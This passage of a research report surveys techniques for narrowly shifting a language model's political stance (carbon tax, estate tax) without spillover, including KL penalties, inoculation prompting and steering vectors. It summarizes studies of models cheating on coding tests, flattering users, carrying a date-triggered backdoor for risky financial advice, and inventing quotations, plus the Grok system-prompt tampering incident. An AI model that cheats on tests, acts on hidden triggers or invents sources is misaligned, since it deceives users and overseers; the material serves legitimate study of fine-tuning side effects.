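With the KL penalty, the model could not learn any of the new meanings. The original model assigns nearly all its probability to 6 as the answer to 4 + 2, so every step toward 8 incurred a large penalty. None of the other defenses in this test prevented the model from learning the new meanings. However, with the "evil" direction, accuracy on school math fell to 38.3% in reinforcement learning, compared with 66.3% for the untrained model.

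The Faroese result shows that a penalty on the training data doesn't block all new learning, but Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often the penalty would hurt real tasks. Reversing a firm political stance seems closer to swapping plus and times than to learning Faroese, because the original model already has a confident answer that the training must overturn. Applying the penalty only to protected issues should remove most of the conflict between the penalty and the training.

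A developer who can't control the training loss may be able to use selected examples to improve replay. The model from the ordinary training run on the carbon tax will have spillover, so the developer can use it to choose them. This involves generating the original model's answers on many protected issues, measuring how much less probable each answer is under the ordinarily trained model, and replaying the answers with the largest drops. The selection should exclude the issues in the final test to keep that test fair.

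### Confining a behavior to one system prompt

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how far a trained behavior spreads from one system prompt to others. They propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that appears when there is no system prompt, and that this persona also influences its behavior under every other prompt. If so, a behavior trained under a prompt close to the default should spread widely, because the training changes the shared persona, while one trained under a more unusual prompt should stay more local.

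To test this, they trained 120 models based on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each learned one of four behaviors (mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering users about math or cheating on coding tests) under one of 15 system prompts. They measured how narrow the result was as

Narrowness = rate under the trained prompt − average rate under other prompts

Before training, they also measured how far the model's average activations under each prompt were from its activations under the default. This distance correlated with narrowness, at an average of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. They then tried first training Qwen to answer under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would by default. When Qwen then learned to cheat under the mentor prompt, the cheating spread fully to other prompts, and narrowness fell from 18.5 points to −0.1. A stance trained under no system prompt, or under "You are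 a helpful assistant", will therefore probably spread the most.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, *persona-preserving regularization*, trains the behavior under one system prompt and adds a KL penalty under the default prompt. They taught models to mention goblins or to cheat under "You are a helpful assistant", then tested them under that prompt and many others. The table shows Qwen's results.

| Method | Goblins, trained prompt | Goblins, other prompts | Cheating, trained prompt | Cheating, other prompts |
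|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 56.0% | 39.4% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Forward KL | 61.0% | 4.5% | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| Replay | 62.7% | 4.0% | 85.1% | 9.2% |

Replay worked about as well as the penalty. Both also protected prompts the penalty never covered, including those for a noir detective and an amnesiac. On Llama, goblins were confined about as well, but the model still cheated in about 25% of its answers under other prompts.

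In reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues compared this penalty, applied under the default prompt, with the usual KL penalty, applied under the training prompt. Without a penalty, Qwen learned to cheat in 42% to 55% of its answers, depending on the test prompt. Both penalties almost eliminated the cheating. Accuracy under the training prompt rose from 38.0% to 44.2% with the penalty under the default prompt, but only to 40.7% with the usual one. This advantage is uncertain because results varied by several points between runs. It does fit the pattern that a penalty interferes less with learning when it applies to prompts other than the training prompts.

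This method confines a behavior to a prompt, but under that prompt the behavior can still spread to unrelated topics. The clearest evidence comes from another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which Llama learned to give risky financial advice when the system prompt contained a trigger, such as a particular date. On general questions outside finance, the penalty reduced the share of harmful answers from between 28% and 49% to below 5% when the trigger was absent, but the share stayed at about 60% when it was present.

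A tenants' association could use this method to train a model to support rent control under the prompt "You speak for the association". The model would probably keep its usual views without that prompt. But the association's users would always get the model with the prompt, and the method would not stop its views on other issues, such as abortion, from changing with the prompt present.

### What a version for topics would need

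To confine a stance to a topic, the developer would have to ask the penalty questions under the same system prompt as the target questions. The model would then have to use the content of the question, rather than the prompt, to tell when the new stance applies. This is harder than recognizing a fixed string of tokens, because people can ask about a carbon tax in many ways, some of which never use the word "tax".

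The penalty prompts should include questions that resemble the target questions in everything but the issue. If the target questions include requests for blog posts in favor of a carbon tax, the penalty prompts should include requests for blog posts about income tax and gun control. Otherwise the model could learn to apply its new lean to all blog posts. Questions that combine issues, such as whether a carbon tax is better than a higher minimum wage, should be left out of both sets, because some change in the answer is reasonable.

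The largest uncertainty is how far the protection would extend beyond the issues included in the penalty. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty applied under one prompt also protected the model's answers under many others, perhaps because the prompts share a default persona. If a model's political views depend on a shared direction or an inferred author, penalizing changes on twenty issues might similarly protect its views on hundreds, though Azarbal and colleagues' results suggest the protection would extend less far.

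The published work on political spillover doesn't show whether penalizing departures from the original model's answers on some issues also protects its views on others. Graham and colleagues mixed in generic data but not the original model's answers on protected issues, and Zhang and colleagues froze neurons. A small first experiment could train a model on the carbon tax, apply the penalty to half of the protected issues, and test whether its answers on the other half change.

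### Choosing the weight

Published penalty weights are a poor guide to choosing one, because a weight's effect depends on the prompts, the training settings and whether the code sums or averages the penalty over tokens. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) varied the weight while training Qwen2.5 models on tasks such as simplifying text and writing headlines. They measured forgetting as the drop in average score on six general benchmarks, and learning as the gain in similarity to reference answers on the new task. They also tried approximate replay, adding one passage of web text for each training example.

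| Weight | Forgetting, no replay | Learning, no replay | Forgetting, with replay | Learning, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

A weight of 0.01 nearly eliminated forgetting here, but the same weight barely limited harmful medical advice in Kaczér and colleagues' experiment. The most useful result for a developer is that a small penalty and replay worked better together than either alone. With a weight of 0.001 and replay, the models learned as much as with ordinary training and forgot less than a fifth as much. However, these benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so a model could keep all its scores even if its political views changed.

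Riemer and colleagues used web text to stand in for the models' original training data, which isn't public. They also tried examples that the models generated themselves, but these weren't varied enough to help. Replay with the model's own answers did work for Kaczér and colleagues and for Zhao and colleagues, so the variety of the prompts may be what matters. A developer should write or collect varied questions and use the model only to generate the answers.

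For the carbon tax, the ordinary training run has a penalty weight of zero, so it shows how large the KL divergence on the penalty prompts becomes without a penalty. The developer can then try weights about three times apart, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and save several checkpoints from each run. The best weight is the smallest one that keeps changes on protected issues not covered by the penalty prompts within the tolerance once the model reaches the chosen target shift. If no weight does so, longer training may help, since Azarbal and colleagues found that it improved the trade-off under a KL penalty.

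### What failure looks like

If the penalty weight is too high, support for the carbon tax stops rising, which is easy to notice. Before lowering the weight, the developer should check whether the penalty prompts accidentally include the target issue or a linked issue.

A model that keeps its original answers only on the penalty prompts is harder to notice. As with the training data, the developer has to hold back some protected issues from the penalty to detect this. The developer should also hold back whole formats, such as poems or replies to an angry user, because the model may keep its stance only in the formats that the penalty covers.

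A low average divergence can also be misleading. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that most of its fine-tuning runs stayed within 0.3 nats per token of the model they started from. The 200-token essay that changed sides on gun control averaged only about 0.001, so developers need the stance scores to judge whether the penalty worked. The mean shift is especially important because the penalty allows small moves in the same direction on many issues.

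Spillover may also stay hidden until a prompt contains some cue, as harmful behavior did in *Conditional misalignment*. Its experiments covered mixing in harmless data, later training on harmless data, and inoculation prompts, but not KL penalties. A penalty that uses only separate, plainly worded questions could likewise leave spillover that appears only when a cue is present. The developer can check for this by asking the model about the minimum wage right after it has defended the carbon tax in the same conversation.

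## Supplying the general lean during training and then removing it

A KL penalty discourages changes to a model's other answers, while another group of methods tries to remove the cause of those changes. Fine-tuning changes the weights only to the extent that the model's predictions differ from the sample answers. If something outside the weights already makes the model lean right during training, the model predicts right-leaning answers more easily, so training does less to build a right lean into the weights. The developer then removes that outside influence, and ideally the lean disappears with it.

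Researchers have used prompts, vectors added to the activations and removable sets of weights to supply the unwanted trait during training. They tested these methods on traits such as speaking Spanish, writing in capitals and being malicious. Nobody appears to have tested any of them on a model's view of a single political issue, although one experiment used political labels in a similar way.

### Inoculation prompting

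In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a model as usual, except that every training example includes an instruction to show the unwanted trait. They then use the model without the instruction.

In their clearest experiment, they rewrote the answers to school math problems in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 picked up both habits, even on unrelated questions. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later replied in English and still often used capitals. When the instruction was to capitalize instead, it later replied in Spanish with normal capitalization. The separation wasn't perfect, because the Spanish instruction also weakened GPT-4.1's use of capitals, though this did not happen with Qwen2.5-7B.

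A simplified calculation shows why the method can separate two traits. When a model chooses between two options, each training step pushes it toward the sample answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability it already gives that answer. Suppose the model would reply in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 99% of the time with it. The instruction then cuts the push toward Spanish from 0.99 to 0.01. The instruction doesn't directly affect the use of capital letters, so the model still has to learn that.

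Tan and colleagues also trained models on insecure code, on cheating at tasks and on odd tastes in art and music, and all three made the models harmful in general. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" prevented most of the general harm, and the models kept the narrow habit after the prompt was removed. This resembles what a developer wants in politics, which is to keep the narrow stance without the general lean. For the insecure code, a longer prompt saying that the model's code often has a subtle error also worked, but a similar prompt without that statement did not.

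Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), who developed the method independently in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly brings out the unwanted behavior before training. In four tests, how strongly an instruction did this correlated with how well it kept the model from learning the behavior, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In a fifth test, no instruction brought out the behavior, so this way of choosing failed.

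Small changes in wording can matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better against flattery than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Kaczér and colleagues compared defenses and found that a malicious prompt was one of the weaker ways to keep harmful behavior from spreading.

### Preventative steering

*Preventative steering*, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025), replaces the prompt with a vector. This *persona vector*, v, is the difference between the model's average activations on answers that show the unwanted trait and on answers that show its opposite. During fine-tuning, the program replaces the activations h at one layer with

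h′ = h + εv

where ε sets the strength. After training, the developer stops adding the vector.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared this with inoculation prompting in *Shifting the Gradient*, using data that taught two traits at once. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on "evil" answers written entirely in capitals. A selective method should keep the model from learning the evil trait but still let it learn to write in capitals.

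| Training | "Evil" score (0 to 100) | Capital letters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.9 | 99.4% |
| Inoculation prompts | 31.5 | 54.8% |
| Preventative steering | 37.5 | 50.8% |

Both methods removed about three fifths of the evil and almost half of the capitals. Grant and colleagues had chosen the strengths so that about half of the capitals would remain. Stronger settings blocked nearly all the evil but also blocked the capitals. Their version of inoculation also trained the model on the text of the prompts, which suppressed the harmless trait more than training on answers alone would. Even so, a stance on taxes would probably be weakened more than the capitals were, because it is much more closely related to a general political lean than capitals are to evil.

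The two methods work somewhat differently. The inoculation prompts made the evil answers easier to predict, lowering the average loss from 3.70 to 3.36 nats per token. At the strength in the table, the vector raised it to 3.97. The vector apparently moved the model's activations further in the evil direction than was needed to fit the training answers, so training pushed them back. Once the vector was removed, the trained model's activations pointed less in the evil direction than they had before training.

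That overshoot is harmless when the trait is evil, because the original model already scored about zero, the bottom of the scale. But a model can move in either direction on a political scale, so if a developer adds a strong right-leaning vector during training and then removes it, the model could end up further left on gun control than it was before.

Steering can also affect behavior that the vector wasn't meant to represent. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three models on data that taught them to make things up, while adding a vector for that habit. At the highest steering strength, the models still made things up in 70% to 95% of cases, but their compliance with harmful requests on one standard test fell by 39 to 85 percentage points. Part of that fall may have reversed an effect of the training data, which alone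 had made the models far more compliant. Scores for general knowledge and coherence barely changed, so a developer relying on them would not have noticed the change in compliance. A developer who tries a political vector should therefore test refusals as well as political stances.

### Inoculation adapters

A prompt can't supply a trait that the model refuses to show or doesn't have. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) use a LoRA adapter instead. They train one adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone and freeze it. With that adapter attached, they train a second one on data that teaches both the wanted and the unwanted trait. Then they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

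In one of their nine setups, the training data was dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. They wanted Qwen2.5-7B to learn French without becoming harmful in general. They trained the first adapter on 5,000 ordinary conversations that another model had rewritten to be malicious, then trained the second on the French advice. The finished model was less harmful than one trained with an inoculation prompt and used about as much French.

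In a harder setup, the training answers were French text in a cipher that shifts each letter by an amount depending on its place in the word, so they never contained a readable French word. With an adapter that already supplied the cipher, Llama-3.1-70B learned to speak French without reliably learning to use the cipher. An inoculation prompt that described the cipher failed because the model couldn't follow it.

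On average across the nine setups, the basic adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. Riché and colleagues built two more versions with *gates*, small trained components that adjust how strongly the first adapter acts on each token. These versions kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. The confidence intervals are too wide to show how much better any adapter is than the older methods.

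A KL penalty on neutral text did worst in this comparison, but that is weak evidence about stance training, because Riché and colleagues wanted habits such as speaking French to spread to every subject, and a KL penalty discourages all spreading. Someone changing a model's stance on one issue wants the new stance to appear in every format, but only on that issue.

### A committed conservative and the estate tax

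Suppose a developer wants a left-leaning model to support abolishing the estate tax, a US tax on large inheritances. The developer puts "You are a committed conservative" before every training question, trains the model on answers in favor of abolition, and then removes the prompt. Ideally, the model would still support abolition, in essays as well as direct answers, but go back to its original views on guns, abortion and the minimum wage.

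This is difficult because the prompt also predicts the target stance. Most committed conservatives want to abolish the estate tax, so a model with this prompt will already support abolition, and training will have little effect. Spanish and capitals are easier to separate because the model can learn either without the other, whereas the answers in the estate tax data show a conservative lean mainly by supporting abolition.

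A toy model shows what could go wrong. Let the log-odds of a conservative answer on any issue be

starting value + general lean + issue-specific view

where log-odds are ln[p / (1 − p)]. Assume that training changes the general lean and the view on the estate tax by equal amounts, because both make the sample answers more probable. The original model gives the conservative answer 20% of the time on both the estate tax and gun control. The conservative prompt adds 3 to the general lean, which raises both figures to 83%. Training continues until the model supports abolition in 95% of its answers, except in the run that the developer stops early.

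| Training | Abolish the estate tax | Conservative answer on gun control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Ordinary | 95% | 69% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 49% | 33% |
| With the conservative prompt, then without it | 49% | 33% |

The prompt reduces the spillover, but only as much as stopping ordinary training early would. It also hides the problem from the developer, who sees 95% support during training but gets 49% afterwards. Training for longer would increase both support on the target issue and the spillover.

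Real models may do better than this. In the insecure code experiment, the malicious prompt removed most of the general harm, but the model kept writing insecure code. Tan and colleagues suggest that it kept doing so because the prompt targeted the general harm. A prompt that supplies the lean but not the stance might similarly let the model learn the stance.

### Naming the lean or naming the other issues

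The prompt could name only issues other than taxes, as in "You support gun rights and oppose abortion." If the model infers that such a person is a conservative, this prompt will work much like the general one. Tan and colleagues found that an indirect link can be enough. They first trained a model to speak Spanish whenever its system prompt was "You are Bob." In later training, that prompt inoculated against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did. A similar link between "You are Alice" and writing in capital letters had a weaker effect.

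If the model doesn't make the inference, the prompt may do nothing. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance went with a high rating. An instruction to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance kept the model from relying on the pattern, but an instruction about food worked much less well. Prompts about a related trait also have inconsistent effects. When Grant and colleagues used prompts about flattery to inoculate against evil, the remaining evil score ranged from 12 to 84, depending on the prompt.

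A third option is to exempt the target explicitly. The table gives the likely effects of all three prompts, which nobody has measured.

| Training prompt | Support for abolition before training | Likely result without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a committed conservative." | High | Less spillover, but a weak target stance |
| "You support gun rights and oppose abortion." | Depends on what the model infers | Somewhere between ordinary training and the first prompt |
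| "You are a committed conservative but have no settled view on the estate tax." | Low, if the model follows the exemption | A strong target stance, with an uncertain effect on spillover |

The exemption keeps the target stance unlikely, so the model still has to learn it. In the toy model, however, the exemption wouldn't reduce spillover at all, because training would still change the general lean as much as before. It could help if the lean has a ceiling, because once a model answers as conservatively as it can, only a change in its view on the estate tax would improve its predictions. The model might also learn to disregard instructions, since every sample answer takes a firm position that, according to the prompt, the model doesn't have.

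General political prompts may also be too weak. *Political Plasticity* (2026) had limited success with prompts that stated only an ideology, so it added the ideology's position on topics such as immigration and vaccine mandates. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), detailed descriptions of a political persona usually moved larger models further from their normal answers than short labels did.

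It is unclear how specific a prompt has to be. Alex Mallen, who worked on the study by Wichers and colleagues, notes that the study needed quite specific instructions to get the best results in supervised fine-tuning, although general ones have worked well in reinforcement learning. The general "malicious, evil" prompt in Tan and colleagues' experiments is a counterexample to the need for specific instructions. The safest approach is to try each candidate prompt on the original model before training. A good prompt moves the model's answers to the right on many protected issues and leaves its answers on the estate tax unchanged.

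An adapter may make this easier, because the developer can choose what it learns through examples. The first adapter's training data could combine conservative answers on guns, abortion and immigration with the original model's answers on the estate tax. The adapter would then make the model lean conservative without giving it the target stance on the estate tax, and no prompt would contradict the sample answers. A vector gives the developer less control. A developer could compute one from issues other than taxes, but Tam found a single partisan direction that affects several issues, so adding the vector would probably change the estate tax answer too.

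### Keeping the target stance

Even a prompt that doesn't predict the target can weaken it. Riché and colleagues point out that if every training example has the same prompt, the model may link everything it learns to that prompt, including what the developer wants to keep. Varying the wording should weaken this link, but in Grant and colleagues' tests, larger sets of prompts also protected less well against evil.

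Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) propose a partial remedy in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. They tested six pairs of traits, such as writing in French and writing in capitals. In each case, most training answers showed both traits and 5% showed only the wanted one. They repeated these clean answers until they made up a quarter of the training data, gave them ordinary or unrelated prompts, and kept the inoculation prompt on the other answers. On average, the models kept more of the wanted trait and showed less of the unwanted one than with standard inoculation. Repeating the clean answers with the inoculation prompt helped less, so the change of prompt mattered too.

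For the estate tax, this means training on some answers without the conservative prompt. These answers must support abolition without suggesting a conservative author, which is hard to judge by reading them. Graham and colleagues' dry economics answers, for example, still caused spillover. Misjudging them matters, because unwanted behavior rose substantially when Dymkiewicz and colleagues mixed answers with both traits into the clean set, while leaving the inoculation prompt on clean answers did little harm.

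The most promising clean answers are arguments from the left, such as a progressive case for replacing the estate tax with a tax on what heirs receive. The developer can check such answers by training a copy of the model on them alone and measuring the spillover to other issues. Replaying the original model's answers on gun control under ordinary prompts may protect its views on that issue, but it probably won't restore the target stance. In the test with French and capitals, clean answers that were neither French nor capitalized left the model using little more French than before training.

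Suppressing the lean also does not necessarily restore the original views. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that models inoculated against agreeing with false claims rarely corrected those claims. Similarly, a model that originally took a clear position on gun control might become evasive when it stops giving conservative answers.

### The nearest political test

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on political answers written from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. In one version, each training prompt carried a label with the viewpoint of its answer. The researchers then tested the model with the label "UNBIASED", which it had never seen in training. They gave the model pairs of requests from opposite sides of the same topic, and a judge model decided whether it had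 treated both sides evenly.

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Original, told to be unbiased | 82.0% |
| Trained without labels | 49.8% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% |

Correct labels prevented just under half of the loss in even-handedness. Shuffled labels didn't help, so the benefit depended on the labels matching the answers. This is some evidence that a model can link a political slant to its prompt instead of adopting it generally. But the training data covered many issues and leaned both ways, and the researchers replaced the label after training rather than removing it. They also didn't have to preserve a target stance, which is the hardest part of the estate tax problem.

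The developer could test this directly by training one model with each of the three prompts and comparing them with ordinary training. Another run should use an irrelevant prompt, such as "You are a perfume designer", to measure how much the new stance comes to depend on a fixed prompt regardless of its content. The developer would measure every model without its training prompt, because support for abolition with the conservative prompt present is almost no evidence of what the model has learned. *Conditional misalignment* also found that prompts resembling an inoculation prompt can bring the unwanted trait back, so a good score without any prompt isn't enough. The method is worth using only if it produces less spillover than ordinary training stopped at the same level of support for abolition.

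## Steering or editing one issue without stance training

A developer who wants an assistant to support a carbon tax can, instead of training it on sample answers, state the position in the system prompt, add a steering vector to the model's activations each time it runs, or edit a few of its weights. The evidence on prompts and steering vectors comes from political answers, but most of it concerns a model's overall lean rather than its view on one issue. The evidence on weight editing comes from changing what a model reports about politicians' opinions.

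### A position in the system prompt

The system prompt is part of a model's input in every conversation, and every token the model generates depends partly on it. An instruction in it about one political issue can therefore affect an answer about baseball.

For a few hours on May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept telling X users about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they asked about something unrelated. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then brought up attacks on white farmers. The Star's *Why was Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok preoccupied with South Africa's racial politics?* (2025) describes similar replies to questions about video games and the return of the HBO name.

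In a statement quoted by 404 Media, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI reversed it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the company admitted the change had bypassed its review process for prompts. *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (Kachwala, 2025) reports that xAI also promised to publish Grok's system prompts and have people monitor its answers around the clock.

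The exact wording of the change to Grok's prompt is uncertain, so it is hard to tell whether a more careful instruction would have stayed on topic. Grok produced a supposed copy when a social scientist asked, but Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warns against trusting a chatbot's account of its own prompt.

Grok's failure also differs from spillover as defined here. Grok raised an issue nobody had asked about, and the news reports don't show whether its stance on taxes or abortion changed. A test that only scores the lean of answers on protected issues could miss this kind of failure. After adding a carbon tax instruction, a developer should also count how often the model mentions carbon taxes in answers about cooking or sport.

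Graham and colleagues' prompting experiments give better evidence on spillover. Their economist prompt affected the tone of GPT-4.1's answers on other topics more than the political leaning of those answers. When they gave the model left-leaning sample answers and instructed it to keep the same values everywhere, the political leaning shifted too. A prompt can apparently affect other topics less than fine-tuning does if it doesn't include an instruction to adopt a general outlook.

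Prompting hardly changes some stances. Alali and colleagues tried several prompting techniques and found none that changed the models' stances on the blockade of Qatar or the oppression of Palestinians. Among the models they tested, Mistral-7B's stances were the easiest to change and Grok-3-mini's the hardest. The developer therefore has to check that the instruction changes the target stance at all.

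A sensible instruction would say when it applies, for example, "If the user asks about taxing carbon emissions, support such a tax. Otherwise, don't raise the subject." A safer option would be to have a program add the instruction only to conversations about the tax, so all other conversations start from the original prompt.

### Building a vector from contrasting answers

In ordinary steering, unlike the preventative kind, the developer leaves the weights alone and adds the vector while the model answers users.

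A developer builds a steering vector by subtracting the model's average activations on texts that oppose a position from its average activations on texts that support it. If activations had only two coordinates and averaged (3, 2) on the supporting texts and (2, 2) on the opposing texts, the vector would be (1, 0).

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, applied this method to attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them. For each head, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell liberal texts from conservative ones, using 1,280 of each. They then steered the 256 heads whose classifiers did best. The vector for a head is

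v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the head's average activations on the two kinds of text. Dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1. As the model writes, the program adds α × σ × v to the head's output. Here α is the chosen strength, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along v, which makes the push comparable across heads.

At a strength of 25, steering moved the model's position on the Political Compass in the intended direction with all 11 phrasings of the prompt. Vectors built from English texts also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, but in some languages the model often stopped giving usable answers. Steering toward liberal answers raised the average number of unusable replies to the questionnaire's 62 statements from 0.6 to 32.8 in Turkish, and steering toward conservative answers raised it from 2.9 to 25.6 in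 Romanian. In English the average never exceeded 1.4. A developer who chooses the strength using only English questions could therefore pick one that makes the assistant unusable in Turkish.

These vectors represent liberal and conservative writing in general, and the Political Compass measures only overall position. Kim and colleagues show more clearly how broadly such a vector affects a model's views, because they steered models on nine separate issues. Their vectors came from prompts that mentioned no issue, yet stronger steering produced more slanted essays on all nine. The effect was most reliable for immigration and abortion, and weaker for free speech and trust in science. Steering even worked on the 2023 United Auto Workers strike, which took place after Llama 2's training data ended.

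Steering strength correlated more strongly with slant in Llama 2 (0.61) than in Mistral and Vicuna (about 0.4 each). Liberal steering also made essays on gun control and climate change longer, and at strengths above 30 the text became incoherent.

### Why a vector for one issue carries the general lean

Building the vector only from texts about a carbon tax doesn't make it specific to that tax. Texts for and against the tax also tend to differ in their vocabulary, the experts they cite and the kind of author they suggest. Averaging many texts removes accidental differences but keeps systematic ones. If most of the supporting texts sound progressive and most of the opposing texts sound conservative, the difference between the averages will include the general left–right direction.

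The developer can reduce this by choosing the texts in pairs. For example, a conservative economist's case for the tax can be paired with another conservative economist's case against it, and the same can be done with trade unionists. The texts for and against the tax would then have about the same general lean, which would mostly cancel in the subtraction. But a model may still treat support for the tax as a sign of a left-leaning author, whatever the rest of the text suggests.

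*Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* comes closest to building issue-specific vectors, with separate ones for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions. It measures their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Although economic equality is a left-leaning position and state authority in civil matters is a right-leaning one, their vectors had a similarity of 0.85 at layer 8 of Llama 3 8B. At layer 28, the similarity was −0.17.

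Whether a vector looks narrow therefore depends on the layer. The developer should measure similarity at the layers used for steering, which were 15 to 25 in that study. Low similarity suggests that a vector is narrow but doesn't prove it, so the developer should also steer with the economic vector and ask the model about abortion. Even an economic vector that didn't affect other categories would be too broad to change only the model's view on a carbon tax, since the economic category covers jobs, taxes and banking.

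### Removing the shared part

If the developer knows the general left–right direction, simple arithmetic can remove it from the carbon tax vector. Let v be that vector and g the general direction, with a length of 1. The product v·g, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results, measures how much of v lies along g. The corrected vector is

v′ = v − (v·g) g

If v = (1, 0), as in the earlier example, and g = (0.6, 0.8), then v·g = 0.6, and the shared part is 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48). Subtracting it from v leaves v′ = (0.64, −0.48). The dot product of v′ and g is 0.384 − 0.384 = 0, so the corrected vector has no component along the general direction.

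This doesn't guarantee that the model's stances on protected issues stay the same. In this invented example, the model's stance on each issue depends on how far its activations lie along a direction for that issue, and every direction points toward the left-wing stance. The last column is for the corrected vector after rescaling it to push the model's stance on the carbon tax as much as the original vector does.

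| Issue | Direction | Push from v | Push from v′ | Push from v′, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Same-sex marriage | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Minimum wage | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Gun control | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | −0.28 | −0.44 |

The correction fully protects same-sex marriage, because its direction in this example is exactly the general lean. The minimum wage shares more with the carbon tax than just that lean, so it still shifts three quarters as much as before for the same push on the carbon tax. Gun control moves to the right because it overlaps with the carbon tax less than their shared lean would predict, so subtracting the whole lean overcorrects. Real activations have thousands of coordinates (4,096 at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B), which gives the directions more room to differ, so the overcorrection may be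 smaller. The developer could also subtract the minimum wage direction, but each subtraction can weaken the push on the carbon tax.

The general direction is also hard to estimate. Tam compared two estimates at layer 18, using tweets by members of Congress. The difference between the average Republican and Democratic activations ranked a random Republican tweet as more Republican than a random Democratic one 71.5% of the time, compared with 94.5% for the direction learned by a classifier. Removing only the difference between averages could leave much of the partisan signal in place. But the direction that best identifies a party isn't necessarily the one that most affects answers. Gurgurov and colleagues chose the difference between averages partly because earlier work had found it more effective for steering, so both directions are worth trying.

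Removing even the better estimate from the activations didn't eliminate the model's general lean. In Tam's test, the model still wrote that Medicare for All would "be a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that the lean may be spread through the weights, may have several dimensions, or may reappear in later layers. The last possibility is a particular problem for a corrected vector, because later layers could produce a general lean from the model's support for the tax even if the vector contains none where the developer adds it. The developer therefore has to check the model's answers, since checking the vector alone could miss this.

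### Steering only when the question concerns the issue

Conditional steering restricts when the vector acts. A classifier reads the prompt, and the program changes the activations h to

h′ = h + c × α × v

where c is 1 if the prompt concerns the carbon tax and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier can be a separate small model. It can also be a rule that compares the prompt's activations with the average for known carbon tax questions and sets c to 1 if they are similar enough.

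When c is 0, the model computes exactly what the original model would, which no form of fine-tuning guarantees. How narrow the method is therefore depends mostly on the classifier, which must be very accurate when the topic is rare. If 200 of 100,000 conversations concern the carbon tax, and the classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly accepts 1% of the rest, the program would steer 190 conversations about the tax and 998 about something else, so 84% of the steered conversations would be off topic. Many of the mistakes would probably involve neighboring subjects such as fuel duty, where an unwanted shift is easy to overlook. A stricter threshold would reduce these mistakes but miss more questions that describe the tax without naming it.

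If steering changes only the model's answers on the target issue, they could contradict its answers on linked issues. The classifier should therefore also accept questions about whatever the new stance entails, and the developer has to check that the vector moves those answers in the right direction.

The guarantee also covers only a single computation. Once the model has defended the carbon tax, its answer stays in the conversation and can influence what it writes next about the minimum wage, even with steering turned off. If a user asks for a comparison of the two policies, the vector acts on the whole answer.

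Applying the vector only to relevant questions doesn't prevent side effects within those answers. Tam steered a model on 150 political prompts and found that it sometimes invented quotations from real people. At the lowest strength, steering right on Medicare for All produced a quotation attributed to the Republican Mo Brooks, predicting a tax increase of 20 to 30%. Steering left on expanding the Supreme Court produced one attributed to Barack Obama. Tam could find no source for either. A carbon tax assistant that invents endorsements would be worse than one with no position, so the developer should check quotations and figures as well as the stance.

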